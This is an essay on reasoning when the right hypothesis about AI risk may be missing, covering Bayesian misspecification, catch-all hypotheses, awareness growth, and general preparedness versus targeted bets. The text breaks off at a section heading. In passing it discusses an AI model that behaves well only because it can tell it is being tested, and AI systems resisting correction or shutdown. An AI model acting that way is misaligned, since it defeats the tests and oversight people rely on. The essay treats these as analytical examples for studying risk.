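# Acting when the right hypothesis may be missing: high-variance strategies, general preparedness and targeted bets in AI risk

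## What it means for the right hypothesis to be missing

Most work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) starts from a list of ways things could go wrong. An AI system might pursue goals its makers never intended, or a terrorist group might use one to design a pathogen. A threat model is a specific account of how a harm would come about. Researchers put much of their effort into targeted bets, which are projects that are useful mainly if one particular threat model is right.

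Some people suspect that nobody has yet proposed the right hypothesis about AI risk. There may be a danger that nobody has described, or a route to a good outcome that nobody has thought of. They often conclude both that people should favour high-variance strategies, which have an unusually wide spread of good and bad outcomes, and that people should build general preparedness, meaning the resources, skills and institutions that would help against whichever threat appeared. These are very different responses to an unclear future, and an argument for one need not support the other. The question is which of them, if either, the suspicion supports.

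### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

Bayesian reasoning, the standard mathematical account of learning from evidence, needs a list to work on. The list is the hypothesis space, the set of possibilities to which a reasoner assigns probabilities. Before she sees any data she gives each entry a starting probability, its prior, and the priors add up to one. When data arrive she multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of getting exactly those data if that hypothesis were true. Then she divides every product by the total, so that the results (the posterior probabilities) add up to one again. For a finite list, the rule that Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, give in general form comes to

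$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

where $E$ is the evidence and the sum runs over all the hypotheses on the list.

The division in Bayes' rule distributes all of the reasoner's confidence among the hypotheses on her list, even if they all predicted the evidence badly. A hypothesis that isn't on the list in effect has a prior of zero, and multiplying that by any likelihood still gives zero.

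Risk, uncertainty and unawareness are different ways of not knowing. Someone drawing a ball from an urn that she knows holds 30 red balls and 70 black ones faces risk, because she knows the chances but not which colour will come out. If nobody has told her the proportion of red to black, she is uncertain about the probabilities themselves. The extreme case is what the philosopher Richard Bradley calls severe uncertainty. *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, by Chloé de Canson, quotes his definition, in which the reasoner has "no non-arbitrary basis" for assigning a probability. Unawareness means not having thought of a possibility at all. If the urn also contains a wasp, and it never occurred to her that it might, she has no probability for that, precise or vague.

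A researcher who suspects that the list of AI threats is incomplete hasn't thought of the missing threat, but she knows there may be one. The natural way to represent this is to add an entry for "something not on my list", which philosophers call a catch-all. She can give this entry a probability, but it doesn't describe any particular threat. Whether adding it helps depends on what goes wrong without it.

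### Updating when the truth is absent

Statisticians call a model misspecified when its hypothesis space does not contain the truth. Take a fair coin, and a reasoner who considers only two hypotheses about it: that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time, and that it lands heads 70 per cent of the time. She starts with even odds. In 100 flips the coin lands heads 50 times, about as fair a showing as a coin can give. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.4 by 0.4/0.7, and each tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.3. Fifty of each come to

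$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.7}\right)^{50}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)^{50} = \left(\frac{8}{7}\right)^{50} \approx 790.$$

So she now believes, at odds of about 790 to 1, that the coin leans towards tails, which is false even though her arithmetic is correct. More data won't correct her belief. After 1,000 flips with 500 heads, the odds would be about $10^{29}$ to 1.

If the 0.4 hypothesis were true, 500 or more heads in 1,000 flips would turn up about once in ten billion tries. The updating rule doesn't reveal this poor fit because it only compares the hypotheses with one another, and 0.7 did far worse. A reasoner who separately checks how well her favourite hypothesis fits the data can find out that something is wrong, but not what it is. After the first 100 flips, she could easily have dismissed the poor fit as chance, since a coin with a bias of 0.4 gives 50 or more heads nearly 3 per cent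 of the time.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, belief concentrates on whichever hypotheses on the list are closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, as data accumulate. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a version for much richer models and gives conditions that determine how fast belief concentrates.

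The divergence of a hypothesis from the truth is an average over outcomes, weighted by how often each one really occurs. The quantity averaged is the natural logarithm of the probability the truth gives the outcome divided by the probability the hypothesis gives it. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly, and it grows when the hypothesis gives little probability to outcomes that happen often. When the truth is a fair coin, the divergence is about 0.020 per flip for the 0.4 hypothesis and about 0.087 for the 0.7 hypothesis. The gap of 0.067 adds up to roughly 6.7 over 100 flips, and raising $e$ to that power gives back the odds of about 790.

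The "closest" hypothesis here is the one that best predicts the data, weighted by how common each kind of datum is. It may not be the closest on what a decision-maker cares about, so a list can do very well by this measure and still lead to someone's death. Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident on one day in 10,000, and the best hypothesis on the list puts the rate at one day in a million. That hypothesis understates the danger a hundredfold, but its divergence from the truth is only about 0.0004 per day, some 56 times smaller than the error of the 0.4 hypothesis about the coin.

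Berk showed that several hypotheses may tie for closest to the truth, and gave an example in which the posterior never settles on one of them. Something similar can happen with the coin if the only hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.4 or 0.6, which are equally far from fair. The odds then depend only on the surplus of heads over tails, and each extra head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5. A surplus of ten either way is ordinary after 100 flips and makes the odds 58 to 1 for the favored hypothesis, while a surplus of 100 is just as ordinary after 10,000 flips and pushes the odds past $10^{17}$ to 1. But the surplus keeps changing sign eventually, so the reasoner moves back and forth between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other, each time on seemingly overwhelming evidence.

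When everyone knows that no hypothesis on the list is true, it is unclear what a posterior probability is a probability of. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) bases its answer on work by Bissiri and colleagues, who showed that the ordinary Bayesian posterior is also the set of beliefs that best balances staying near the prior against fitting the data. Someone who accepts that balance as the right one can keep using the posterior, but she shouldn't read 790 to 1 as the odds that the coin leans towards tails. The ratio ranks two hypotheses on the list without showing whether either deserves belief.

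Strictly speaking, the right hypothesis is nearly always missing. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a reasoner who is part of the world must be smaller than the world, and so can't hold a complete and accurate model of it. The true universe is not among her hypotheses, and theorems that assume it is don't apply to her. But the same is true of a weather forecaster, who leaves out almost every molecule in the atmosphere and can still tell people to bring an umbrella. The argument about AI needs the stronger claim that no hypothesis on the list is close enough to the truth to guide the choice at hand. That doesn't follow from the list being incomplete, so we need evidence to decide whether it holds for AI.

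### Why "something else" does not repair the list

In a 1962 discussion, reprinted in the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015), G. A. Barnard objected to the Bayesian statistician Leonard Savage that nobody can write down all the hypotheses that might explain some data. Savage agreed, but answered that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". He conceded that the probability of "something else" was poorly defined, but thought it "definitely very small". Barnard replied that we do not know the probability that a penny comes up heads, given "something else". Another Bayesian, Dennis Lindley, proposed to write the prior of the unlisted hypotheses as ε, the letter mathematicians use for tiny quantities. Barnard answered that "choice of letter has an emotional significance", and that ε might be anything up to 1.

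The coin example shows how much the answer to Barnard's question can matter. Suppose the reasoner gives 10 per cent to "something else" and 45 per cent each to 0.4 and 0.7. To update, she needs the probability of 50 heads in 100 flips given "something else". If "something else" means a fair coin, that probability is about 8 per cent, and the probability of the catch-all rises from 10 per cent to 63. If it means that all biases are equally likely, the probability of 50 heads is about 1 per cent, and the catch-all rises to 18. If it means a coin with two heads, 50 heads is impossible, and the catch-all falls to zero. In each case she has replaced the catch-all with a hypothesis that has content. The original catch-all does not specify a probability for any result, so no result can count for or against it in the usual way.

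Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, accept this. In their framework, a hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible observation, and the catch-all is the set of all assignments not already listed, with nothing further specified about them. They follow the philosopher Abner Shimony, who suggested in 1970 that the catch-all should get no numerical prior. In one version of their theory, its prior and likelihood stay in the equations as symbols without values. In the other, the reasoner says nothing about the catch-all and makes claims only on the assumption that one of the listed hypotheses is true. In both versions, she can still say how probable one listed hypothesis is relative to another, because the unknown terms cancel, but she can no longer say how probable any of them is outright.

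In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a kitchen for salmonella, and all five come up positive. Each dish has a 1 per cent chance of carrying salmonella if the kitchen is careful and a 20 per cent chance if it is careless, so the result favours the careless kitchen by 20 to the fifth power, a little over three million to one. But a sensible inspector would now wonder whether somebody had contaminated her test strips, a possibility she hadn't considered when she walked in. Even a careless kitchen would produce five positives only about three times in 10,000, while contaminated strips would produce them every time. The three-million-to-one ratio was calculated correctly, but it left out the possibility of contaminated strips, and relying on it could easily have closed a restaurant.

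Savage gave an example of a deeper omission. Asked for the melting point of the element californium, a careful Bayesian would spread her probabilities over all possible temperatures. But californium might turn to vapour without melting, or soften gradually as glass does, and then no temperature would be the right answer. The fault would lie in her ontology, the set of basic concepts in which she states her hypotheses, so adding another hypothesis about melting points would not fix it.

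The catch-all can still be useful, because evidence can bear on how probable it is that a hypothesis is missing even when it can't bear on what that hypothesis is. The philosopher Kyle Stanford draws such evidence from the history of science. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* presents his view that human minds are poorly equipped to exhaust the serious alternatives when the subject is a fundamental theory of nature, and that past scientists often failed to think of respectable hypotheses that would have explained what they saw. Stanford calls these unconceived alternatives. If scientists have missed them often enough, Savage's description of the catch-all's probability as "definitely very small" looks like wishful thinking.

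De Canson goes further and denies that catch-alls pose any special problem. In her example, someone has received a wrapped book and has thought only of novels and poetry. If the friend who gave it loves experimental writing, she may reasonably think the book is probably neither, even if she can't say what else it could be. Yet she may have no idea how likely a novel is relative to a book of poems, though she knows what both are. Since difficulty in assigning a number isn't unique to the catch-all, de Canson concludes that this difficulty is no reason to exclude it.

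This seems right about the probability of the catch-all, but it leaves Barnard's problem mostly unsolved. The book's recipient can reason about the missing item because they know something about the person who chose it. A laboratory that puts 80 per cent on "a danger nobody has described" is admitting a great deal of ignorance, but it still doesn't know which experiment to run. To plan, it must assume something about what the undescribed dangers have in common with one another or with the known ones. The case for general preparedness rests on such an assumption, which may be good but doesn't follow from assigning a probability to the catch-all.

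### When someone thinks of the missing possibility

Sometimes a reasoner adds a new possibility to her hypothesis space, which philosophers call awareness growth. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two kinds, using the example of a person who wonders what film the local cinema is showing and has thought of thrillers and comedies. If it occurs to her that the dialogue might be in easy or difficult French, she splits her old possibilities more finely, which they call refinement. If it occurs to her that the film might be a drama, she adds a possibility outside the old ones, which they call expansion. Ordinary Bayesian updating covers neither, because it describes learning that one of the possibilities already on the list is true.

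The best-known proposal, from the economists Karni and Vierø in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), is that a reasoner who discovers a new possibility should scale down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, keeping the ratios between them the same. For example, someone who gave thrillers 60 per cent and comedies 40, and who now gives dramas 20, should lower thrillers to 48 and comedies to 32. Wenmackers and Romeijn adopt the same rule for scientific hypotheses. If this rule always held, people with an incomplete list of AI threats could add a new one without having to redo their comparisons of the others.

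The rule doesn't always hold. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who sees his partner go into his best friend's house after she said she was working late. He concludes that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then another friend points out that his birthday is coming, and that they may be planning a surprise party. He has learned no new fact about that evening, yet the probability of "affair" ought to fall relative to that of "good friends". Something similar could happen to a company deciding whether to release an AI model that has behaved well in every test. The staff have thought of two explanations, that the model has learned to follow the rules and that it isn't capable of breaking them, and both lead them to expect good behaviour after release. If someone now suggests that the model can tell when it is being tested, bad behaviour becomes more likely relative to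 good, although nobody has run another test.

A defender of the rule might restrict it to cases where the new possibility has no bearing on the old comparison. Anna Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) gives two examples that make this hard. In one, a visitor to the flat Bob shares with his landlord hears singing in the shower, and she assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of them being the singer. Then she realises there might be another tenant. If she gives the other tenant 0.10 and takes it equally from Bob and the landlord, they drop to 0.45 each, which seems sensible.

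The right adjustment is different for a ten-pence coin. Someone knows the coin is fair and believes that the tails side always carries a lion, so he gives heads 0.5 and the lion 0.5. He then learns that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side, and gives that possibility 0.10. The whole 0.10 should come from the lion. If he took 0.05 from heads and 0.05 from the lion, as with the third singer, heads would fall to 0.45 and he would be treating a fair coin as if it favoured tails. The old probabilities are identical in the two cases, with the landlord in the place of heads and Bob in the place of the lion, so no rule that uses only the old probabilities can get both right.

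Mahtani thinks the difference lies in attitudes that people already hold towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. These would also explain why one visitor would be astonished to meet a second tenant and another hardly surprised. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that the reasoner must first work out how the new possibility fits among the old ones, and only then extend her probabilities to it. That sounds like a fair account of what people do with the coin, but it means that the hard part comes before a rule such as reverse Bayesianism can be applied. Steele and Stefánsson say only that the old ratios survive when the discovery is irrelevant to them. Someone would have to understand a new AI threat fairly well before knowing whether it was irrelevant to the old ones.

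### Four properties of a strategy

People who recommend acting on the suspicion that the right hypothesis is missing tend to call their favoured strategy bold, robust, safe or flexible. "Robust" is the most ambiguous of these words. It can mean that a strategy works against many threats, that it can't do much harm, or that the people using it can change course later. A strategy can have any one of these properties, or a wide spread of outcomes, without having the other three.

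A company takes a high-variance action when it publishes the weights of its most capable model. The weights are the numbers that anyone with enough computing power needs to run and modify the model. Outside researchers might use them to discover how to make such systems safe, and criminals might use them to do damage on a scale the company would never have allowed. Publication does not itself defend against any threat. Its worst case is very bad, and the company can't take the weights back.

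A strategy with widely varying outcomes need not have a terrible worst case. A small grant to a mathematician with a peculiar idea about AI safety will most likely produce nothing and might produce a great deal, and if it fails the funder loses roughly the amount of the grant. It is easier to overlook that a strategy with low variance can have a terrible worst case. Suppose one bet wins or loses 10 on the toss of a fair coin, while another measure almost always gains 1 but loses 100 once in 10,000 times. The standard deviation is 10 for the coin toss and about 1 for the measure, but the measure's worst outcome is ten times worse, so choosing it for its low variance does not protect against disaster.

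A permanent public agency with the legal power to inspect any AI company and shut down any AI system might well have that shape. It would be useful against many threats, including some that nobody has named, because shutting a system down addresses many different problems. In most years it would do modest good. But if a would-be dictator got control of the agency, the loss could be enormous, and governments rarely find it easy to abolish a body they have come to depend on. General preparedness of this kind can therefore have a large worst-case loss and leave little room to change course.

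A narrow action can have a small worst-case loss. Suppose an AI company has assembled a data set of virology experiments, fears that a model trained on it could help people make pathogens, and destroys the only copy. The company can lose at most whatever medical use the data might have had. That limit covers only the harm the deletion itself can do, but people who call an action safe can easily confuse it with a limit on harm from other sources. The deletion addresses a single threat model, doesn't widen the spread of outcomes much, and can't be reversed.

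The company that was thinking of publishing its weights could instead keep them on its own servers for a year. This keeps open the option of publishing later, which would be irreversible. Waiting doesn't change how the model behaves inside the company, and the worst case may still be severe if the model misbehaves there or a thief copies it. But waiting changes the spread of outcomes less than publishing would. The value of the option depends on what the company expects to learn during the year. If nobody has thought of the danger, the year may pass without anyone noticing the evidence that should have changed the decision.

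## The case for preparing for surprises in general

### An unknown miracle

In early September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took questions online from a group of invited researchers, nearly all of them anonymous. One asked how he would reassign everybody working on AI safety if he were dictator. He first answered that he didn't know, because he saw no plan that would work. He thought people could still hope for a miracle, and prepare for an "unknown miracle" without knowing its form.

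He used "miracle" to mean that his own model of the problem would turn out to be wrong in some helpful way. It would be a miracle, for example, if very capable AI systems readily accepted correction and shutdown, since he thinks this conflicts with how such systems would reason. Hundreds of AI researchers suddenly taking up safety work would be good news, but it would not count as a miracle because his model allows for it.

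He was pessimistic about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. He expected that once one organisation could build it, others would follow within three months to two years, and that sooner or later one of them would be careless. The first organisation could prevent this only with an AI system powerful enough to stop the rest, and he thought two years was far too little time to make such a system safe to use.

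His example of preparation was a research team. He wanted to test a few ideas, which he called stupid, but this would take a sizeable machine-learning project with trustworthy members who would publish nothing, and no such project seemed to exist. He thought that any world that got a miracle would plausibly need a team like this to make use of it, so he wanted to build one immediately. Turning a safety breakthrough into a working system would still take time, and if the builders published or demonstrated intermediate results, rivals would catch up before they finished. He also did not believe that a company could keep a secret that 150 of its employees knew. If a company waited until the last months to become secretive, nearly all the ingredients would already be public.

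The team is a good example of general preparedness because it isn't tied to any particular idea about safety and serves a stage that many ideas would have to pass through. But "any world" seems too strong. If AGI needed another fifty years of basic science, a closed team would have little to do in the meantime. And if finding the missing idea depended on a stranger reading a published account of someone's failure, secrecy would prevent it.

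Yudkowsky also judged other people's proposals by whether they would leave room for a miracle. When a participant suggested making the public afraid of AGI research, Yudkowsky objected that the fear might delay it only briefly and might make it impossible to run the project that could take advantage of a breakthrough.

### Why he warns against betting on one hope

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the announcement ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke. Yudkowsky defined dignity as an increase in the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so raising the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts for about as much as raising it from a third to a half. People can therefore earn credit for work that barely changes the probability, and Yudkowsky thought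 the same work would leave them better placed if his model was wrong in a way that favoured them.

Yudkowsky also argued against gambling on a clever scheme that almost certainly won't work. Its defender might say that everyone dies if it fails, so people may as well assume that it will succeed. Yudkowsky answered that a surprise of some kind is much more likely than the particular surprise the scheme requires. He added that if expected utility ever did justify staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it exactly once, but in his experience people don't stop at one. Someone who makes five such assumptions, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 1 in 3,125.

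The best-known argument for preparing for a miracle includes an explicit warning against wild gambles. He didn't expect most errors in his model to be helpful. Engineers who are badly wrong about a rocket don't usually find that it reaches its target on half the fuel. He also thought desperate schemes tended to do harm and to draw resources away from people still working on the problem as they actually saw it.

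Within days, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* proposed a more cheerful name for the same strategy. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a losing player's outs are the draws that could still win her the game, and she should plan for one of them even if it is unlikely. Commenters objected that nobody knows all of humanity's outs, though a card player can often work out hers. One contributor to the discussion admitted to knowing of no outs but was working on "some things that outs might require", which sums up the argument for the research team.

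Yudkowsky doesn't think money is the most general preparation, though it might seem so because it can buy nearly anything once the need becomes clear. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, last updated in May 2025, he says that a billion dollars put into AI safety would produce mostly noise, because the field can't tell real progress from the appearance of it. He also says that the worlds that survive "have plans", and people who take responsibility for finding the flaws in their own plans. This fits the 2021 argument better than it first appears to, because people who have spent years finding out why their plans fail are more likely to notice when one of the reasons stops applying.

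People who accept the argument can still change their minds about which preparation it favours. By 2024, for example, MIRI expected to give policy and communications higher priority than research.

### The argument in steps

The argument has a general form that does not depend on Yudkowsky's pessimism.

1. A sizeable share of the dangers from AI, or of the ways to escape them, is on nobody's list.
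2. Targeted bets do little about that share.
3. Some measures would help with it, because unlisted dangers and opportunities make some of the same demands on people as listed ones.
4. People can tell now which measures these are, and would have to build them before the surprise arrives.
5. The measures are worth what they cost, counting both the targeted work that people give up and any harm the measures do.

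Therefore people should move effort from targeted bets to general preparedness.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which concerns transfer, or how far a measure built for known threats also works against unlisted ones. Without this premise, the first two describe a problem that nobody can do anything about, so people might as well work on the listed dangers.

Preparing for one kind of problem should help somewhat with others because, whatever goes wrong, somebody has to notice it, persuade others that it is serious, and get a decision from people with the power to act. Suppose an AI company builds a way to shut down, within an hour, every copy of its model that it runs, in case the model helps a hacker. The company could use the same shutdown in response to almost any kind of alarm. It wouldn't help if nobody noticed the harm, or if thieves were already running a copy elsewhere.

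The transfer premise makes a claim about what unlisted dangers are like, which we can't infer from the probability of the catch-all. We need further assumptions, such as that these dangers will give warning or will require large amounts of computing power. Each assumption makes more preparation possible but excludes the dangers that don't fit it. We can use records of past surprises, in AI and elsewhere, to check how often such assumptions have held.

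The timing in the fourth premise also matters, because preparation has to come first only for things that take longer to build than the warning lasts. People can wait until the surprise arrives before spending money on anything else. Trust between colleagues is a good candidate for early preparation because it takes more than a week to build, but there is little reason to stockpile graphics chips that any company could rent tomorrow.

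None of the five premises is about the spread of outcomes. A measure that softened every disaster would usually narrow that spread, and someone could accept the whole argument while refusing every gamble. The argument supports Yudkowsky's closed team because a miracle would require it, not because the team's possible results vary widely. The team does look like a long shot, since it would probably achieve nothing without a miracle.

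### Capacity, resilience and flexibility

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), without assuming that every known plan fails. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, he favored work that is good in many scenarios and on many moral views, and to which extra effort makes a large difference. He thought strategic analysis and capacity building met both criteria. Capacity building mainly meant assembling capable people, including well-informed donors, who take the future seriously and could respond to new information. He also wanted the AI risk field to develop a culture in which people share what they learn and change their minds.

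Bostrom's July 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* gives the reason for wanting such people most clearly. He describes a hiker who has been fine-tuning her route through a forest and then discovers that the magnet in her compass has come loose, which makes all her corrections worthless. Bostrom calls a discovery like this a crucial consideration because it overturns a conclusion about how to direct one's efforts.

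Bostrom's example from technology policy is whether to fund nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. It promises better medicine and cleaner energy, so people should fund it. But terrorists could use it to make weapons, so perhaps they shouldn't. If somebody will develop it anyway, it is better that responsible people do, which is a reason to fund it after all. But those people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare for the dangers. However, nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way, so starting early might give the most time. Bostrom adds two more reversals and says there is no clear reason to think the sequence ends there.

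A donor who had given everything to nanotechnology at the third step would have regretted it at the fourth, while one who had trained good analysts would still have had them after every reversal. This seems to be the strongest reason for building capacity, and nobody has to guess the next consideration in advance. But the analysts do have to recognise a new consideration when it arises, without being too attached to the previous one.

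Bostrom compares the problem to chess. A player can't calculate every line to the end of the game, so she looks some moves ahead and then judges the position by rough signs, such as how many pieces she has and how freely they can move. Capacity might be a similar sign for people who can't calculate how the future will go. But chess players know which signs to trust because masters have played many games to the end. Nobody has a comparable record of how civilisations with different amounts of capacity fared when they met advanced AI. Bostrom makes a similar point when he contrasts far-reaching altruism with ordinary life, where billions of people have had feedback on what works. Later critics make a stronger version of this objection to capacity building, based on consequences that nobody has thought of.

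In the discussion under *Superintelligence 29*, some readers asked why anyone should prefer work that is good in many scenarios to work with a higher expected value. One of them suspected ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds that decision theorists often regard as a mistake, but then offered a better defence than the chapter had. If people tend to overrate their own projects, the ones that look good under only one set of assumptions are likely to be the most overrated. Suppose a donor expects 10 units of benefit from a targeted project and 7 from a general one, then learns that she usually overestimates targeted projects by 50% and general ones by 10%. Her corrected figures are about 6.7 and 6.4, so the targeted project's lead shrinks from 3 units to about 0.3.

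Bostrom's talk built on one that Nick Beckstead, also a philosopher, had given earlier the same day. Beckstead had distinguished broad attempts to shape the far future from targeted ones. Targeted attempts address a particular risk or development, while broad ones aim to make people better at handling whatever comes, perhaps through better education or better-run governments. Broad attempts rely on the transfer premise in its widest form. A country with good schools and an honest civil service will probably cope better with most emergencies, but its schools also train the people who build dangerous technology, and the benefit may come decades too late to help with AI.

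The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had drawn a related distinction in *Searching for Safety* (1988) between anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, while resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they appear and to learn from them. Anticipation suits dangers that people can predict well. Where they predict badly, he argued, they will spend heavily on preventing dangers that would never have occurred, and will have less left for those that do. He therefore valued general resources such as wealth and knowledge, which people can use for almost anything. His argument assumes that a society survives the danger, as it would a failed dam or a bad drug. Extinction would leave nobody to cope or learn, and *AGI Ruin* treats AGI as a problem that people must solve on the first try.

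Economists have a more exact account of why someone would pay to keep her choices open. David Kreps, in work published in 1979 and developed in 1992, considered a person who chooses between menus now and will choose an item from her menu later. If she knew what she would want, a menu would be worth only as much as the best thing on it. But she may strictly prefer the menu with both fish and steak to either one alone. Kreps proved that if her preferences meet certain conditions, she values a menu $A$ as if by the formula

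$$V(A)=\sum_{s}\max_{x\in A}U(x,s)$$

where each $s$ is a possible future state of mind or of the world, and $U(x,s)$ is how much she would value item $x$ in that state, weighted by how much the state matters to her. One condition is that a larger menu is never worse. Another is that if adding some items to a menu is worth nothing to her, adding them is still worth nothing after the menu has grown in other ways.

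The states in this formula come from her preferences over menus. She never has to list them or explain why she wants both dishes available, so Kreps could use the result to describe someone who expects contingencies she can't foresee. Such a person can coherently give something up for flexibility against surprises she can't describe, which improves on the bare catch-all.

Flexibility helps only when one of the options kept open turns out to be good and people notice in time to choose it, so the formula doesn't show that she is right to pay for it. Suppose a laboratory can commit its staff to one research programme, or pay extra to be able to switch to a second. If the first programme has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing, and the second is worth 10 exactly when the first fails, being able to switch is worth 2. If the actual surprise makes both programmes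 useless, being able to switch is worth nothing.

### Resilience as a policy

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor urge policymakers to pursue resilience. Their starting point is almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and they think people can keep control of it without a technical breakthrough. They also think nobody can put a useful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They conclude that policymakers should prefer measures that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them fail. That standard combines usefulness against many threats with a limit on the harm a measure can do.

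Narayanan and Kapoor take their definition of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who describe it as the capacity of a system to deal with harm while keeping its core functions. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to act before harm occurs, both to limit the damage afterwards and to make harm less likely when there is a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights. The second aim goes further than Wildavsky's idea of recovery and is closer to ordinary prevention.

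"AI as Normal Technology" sorts its proposed measures into four groups. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds knowledge and skill, for example by funding research on AI risks and hiring technical experts into government. The third includes early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and duties to report accidents. The paper calls these three groups "no regret" policies because they would help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth promotes competition, open release of models and a variety of regulators, though the paper concedes that it might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

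"No regret" is an overstatement, since a government may regret not spending the money on something else. The third group also includes defences against identified AI risks, which are targeted bets. Reporting duties and whistleblower protections are better examples of general preparedness, because they let an engineer safely tell a regulator that a model did something strange without having to name the danger. A reporting form that only let people choose from a list of known dangers would lose most of this benefit.

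Money given for "resilience" won't necessarily go to general preparedness, either. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, named AI resilience and health as its first two funding areas. A grant for AI resilience could pay for people who respond to any emergency or for a defence against one kind of cyberattack, and only the first would be general preparedness as this argument uses the term.

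The open release of models fits less naturally under resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing it cautiously, along with the other measures in the last group, while improving governments' readiness to change course. But publication is irreversible, so open release partly reduces that readiness, and it also widens the spread of outcomes. It therefore needs an argument beyond the case for general preparedness.

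They argue mainly against nonproliferation, by which they mean limiting how many organisations can get powerful AI, through export controls, licences or bans on open release. They doubt that governments could enforce such limits as the cost of building models falls. They also think the limits create single points of failure. If most software relies on a few models, one flaw exposes all of it, much as computer worms spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that had relied on keeping model weights secret would also have few other defences if they leaked.

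Yudkowsky wants secrecy and very few builders, while Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available for defence. Both sides recommend their measures as preparation for events that nobody can predict. They disagree about whether the greater threat is an AI system that nobody can control or people who use AI for their own ends. A general argument about missing hypotheses probably cannot settle this disagreement, because each side's view of what would be useful in a surprise already depends on its threat model.

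The best example of transfer in the case for general preparedness is bioterrorism. Restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment would hinder an attacker whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a library book. This is plausible because every route to the attack requires the same materials. The example involves an unanticipated route to a known harm, though, and gives much less reason to expect help against a harm that nobody has described.

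### How large the unlisted share must be

A small calculation shows how the argument depends on transfer. Call the whole risk 1, and let a share $q$ of it come from dangers on nobody's list. The listed risk is then $1-q$. Suppose one threat makes up half the listed risk, and that a year's budget of targeted work would remove 30 per cent of that threat. The same budget spent on general work would remove 10 per cent of all listed risk and 5 per cent of unlisted risk. The total removed is

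$$\text{targeted: } 0.3\times\tfrac12(1-q)=0.15(1-q)$$

$$\text{general: } 0.10(1-q)+0.05q.$$

General work removes more risk than targeted work only when $0.05q > 0.05(1-q)$, which is when $q$, the unlisted share of the risk, is more than one half. If a fifth of the risk is unlisted, targeted work removes 0.12 and general work removes 0.09. If seven tenths is unlisted, targeted work removes 0.045 and general work removes 0.065.

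If general work removes a fraction $t$ of unlisted risk and everything else stays the same, it is the better choice when $q$ is greater than $0.05/(0.05+t)$.

| Unlisted risk removed by general work | Unlisted share above which general work wins |
|---|---|
| 0% | never |
| 1% | 83% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 20% |

If $t$ is zero, general work is never better than targeted work, even for someone who is nearly certain that the real danger is missing from the list. In that case, both kinds of work become useless as $q$ approaches 1, but targeted work stays slightly ahead for every $q$ below 1. People who argue for general preparedness often focus on showing that $q$ is large, but they also need to show that $t$ is large.

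They don't need to know $t$ exactly. If general work is equally likely to remove 10 per cent of unlisted risk or none, the expected reduction is 5 per cent and the threshold is still 50 per cent. But general work can also make unlisted dangers worse, for example by training people who go on to build more dangerous systems. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of removing 5 per cent of unlisted risk and a 20 per cent chance of adding 15 per cent. The expected reduction falls to 1 per cent, and the threshold rises to 83 per cent.

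The result also depends on how the listed risk is divided. In the example, one threat made up half of it. If there were ten listed threats of equal size, spending the budget on one of them would remove 3 per cent of the listed risk, while general work would still remove 10 per cent. General work would then be the better choice even if the list were complete. In that case, the number of known threats is a good reason to prepare broadly, whether or not a hypothesis is missing.

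The threshold also depends on earlier spending. Suppose people have already spent one budget on the largest threat, and spending a second on it would remove 30 per cent of what remains. The second budget would remove $0.105(1-q)$ if spent on the same threat, and $0.085(1-q)+0.05q$ if spent on general work. The threshold therefore falls from one half to about 29 per cent, so someone who puts the unlisted share at 40 per cent should give the first budget to targeted work and the second to general preparedness.

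## The case for high-variance strategies

Yudkowsky wanted a team ready to use an unknown breakthrough. Somebody still has to make the breakthrough, and people who favour high-variance strategies think it will probably come from a project that looked unlikely to work.

### Pace's three claims

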